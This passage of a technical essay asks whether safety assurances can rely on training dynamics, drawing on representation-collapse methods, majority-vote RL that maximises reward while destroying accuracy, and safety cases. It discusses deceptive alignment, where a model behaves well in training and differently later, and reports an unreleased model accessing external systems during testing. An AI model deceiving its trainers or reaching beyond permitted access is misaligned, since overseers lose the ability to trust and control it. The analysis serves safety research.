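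Hubinger's main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well during training and differently later. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment* explains that tests of behaviour can't settle whether this has happened, because a deceptive model and a trustworthy one may perform equally well in training. We therefore need to know which of them training favours. Separable data pose the same problem on a small scale, because scaling up any separating direction drives the loss towards zero. A theorem identifies the direction gradient descent converges to in that case, but no comparable theorem covers the goals of a large language model.

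Hubinger has also proposed that developers write training stories, which describe the kind of model they want and why their training would produce it. A developer writing one for BYOL would have to explain why the predictor changes quickly enough and why the initial weights lie outside the collapsed basin. Stating that the loss measures agreement between views would not be enough.

Developers could have to defend such explanations in safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meant to inform decisions about training as well as deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the argument relied on training dynamics, that context would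 have to include the training procedure, because the argument might fail if the developer changed the optimiser or trained for longer.

Some safety arguments don't require predicting what training will produce. Clymer and colleagues' first category of argument is that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. Containment is another option. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing. In response, OpenAI restricted network access and permissions in its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

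### How each kind of assurance survives changes

Changes to the training procedure affect safeguards against collapse in the loss differently from those in the training dynamics. The table compares a loss that penalises collapse, such as VICReg's, with a training procedure that avoids it, such as SimSiam's.

| Change | Safeguard in the loss | Safeguard in the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| More training | Usually brings the weights closer to an optimum that excludes collapse | Can take the run beyond the period that anyone has tested |
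| New optimiser | Leaves the optima unchanged but may select a different one | Changes the update rule, so the argument must be checked again |
| Larger model | Still penalises collapse, if batches are large enough to detect it | Can help or harm |
| Retuned settings | Can weaken the penalty or change which features survive | Can cross a threshold between learning and collapse |
| Choosing the run with the lowest loss | Counts against collapsed runs | Favours collapsed runs |

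The contrast is clearest when the methods are retuned. Whether BYOL worked without a moving average depended on the predictor's learning rate, whereas a poor choice of crops lowered LeJEPA's accuracy but did not make it collapse. The effect of model size is harder to predict. SimSiam did worse with a ResNet-34 than with either a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-50, so a test on a smaller model could have been too optimistic or too pessimistic about a larger one.

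The last row matters most because choosing the model with the lowest loss is itself a form of optimisation, even though it doesn't change the training dynamics. Gradient descent may almost never reach the constant output, but a search over many runs can still find it. Suppose 1% of runs collapse and collapsed runs have the lowest loss. If a developer trains 10 models and keeps the one with the lowest loss, the chance of keeping a collapsed one is about 10%. With 100 models, it is about 63%.

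### The case for relying on dynamics

Every method relies partly on training dynamics. An anti-collapse term excludes the constant encoder but leaves many other solutions, and training determines which features the encoder keeps. Ordinary supervised networks also depend on the optimiser to find a solution that works on new data, so requiring the loss alone to guarantee good behaviour would rule out nearly all of deep learning.

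An explicit safeguard can also impose the wrong requirement. LeJEPA's penalty pushes embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, but Das and Chaudhari got better accuracy after dropping part of that requirement. If we can't define a good encoder exactly, a procedure that reliably finds good ones may be more useful than a loss that specifies them badly.

Experiments can also directly test a safeguard that depends on the training dynamics. SimSiam, for example, avoids collapse over a wide range of batch sizes and even with outdated targets. Because such tests vary the training procedure, they are better evidence of its stability than repeated runs with identical settings. They may be enough for a developer who plans to use a standard network and a published recipe.

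### The case against

The evidence that training dynamics prevent collapse covers only the setups that someone has tried. Developers often change the setup for unrelated reasons, such as wanting a larger model, a predictor that needs less compute or a longer run. Without a theory that covers the new setup, past success gives limited information about whether it will collapse.

Majority-vote training shows that early success can be misleading. Early in the DAPO run, accuracy rose about as fast as it did with correct answers, so anyone who stopped testing then could have concluded that the labels were unnecessary. A few hundred steps later, the same update rule was destroying what the model had learned while the reward approached its maximum.

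Shafayat and colleagues could detect the decline with a validation set of 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping at the validation peak preserved most of the gain. Training dynamics are therefore much safer to rely on when an independent measure exists. There may be no such measure for deceptive alignment, because aligned and deceptive models behave the same way on a test they can recognise as part of training.

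Looking for degenerate optima takes comparatively little work. Anyone could have found the constant answer by inspecting the majority-vote reward before training, but they could not have predicted from the reward alone whether or when a run would reach it.
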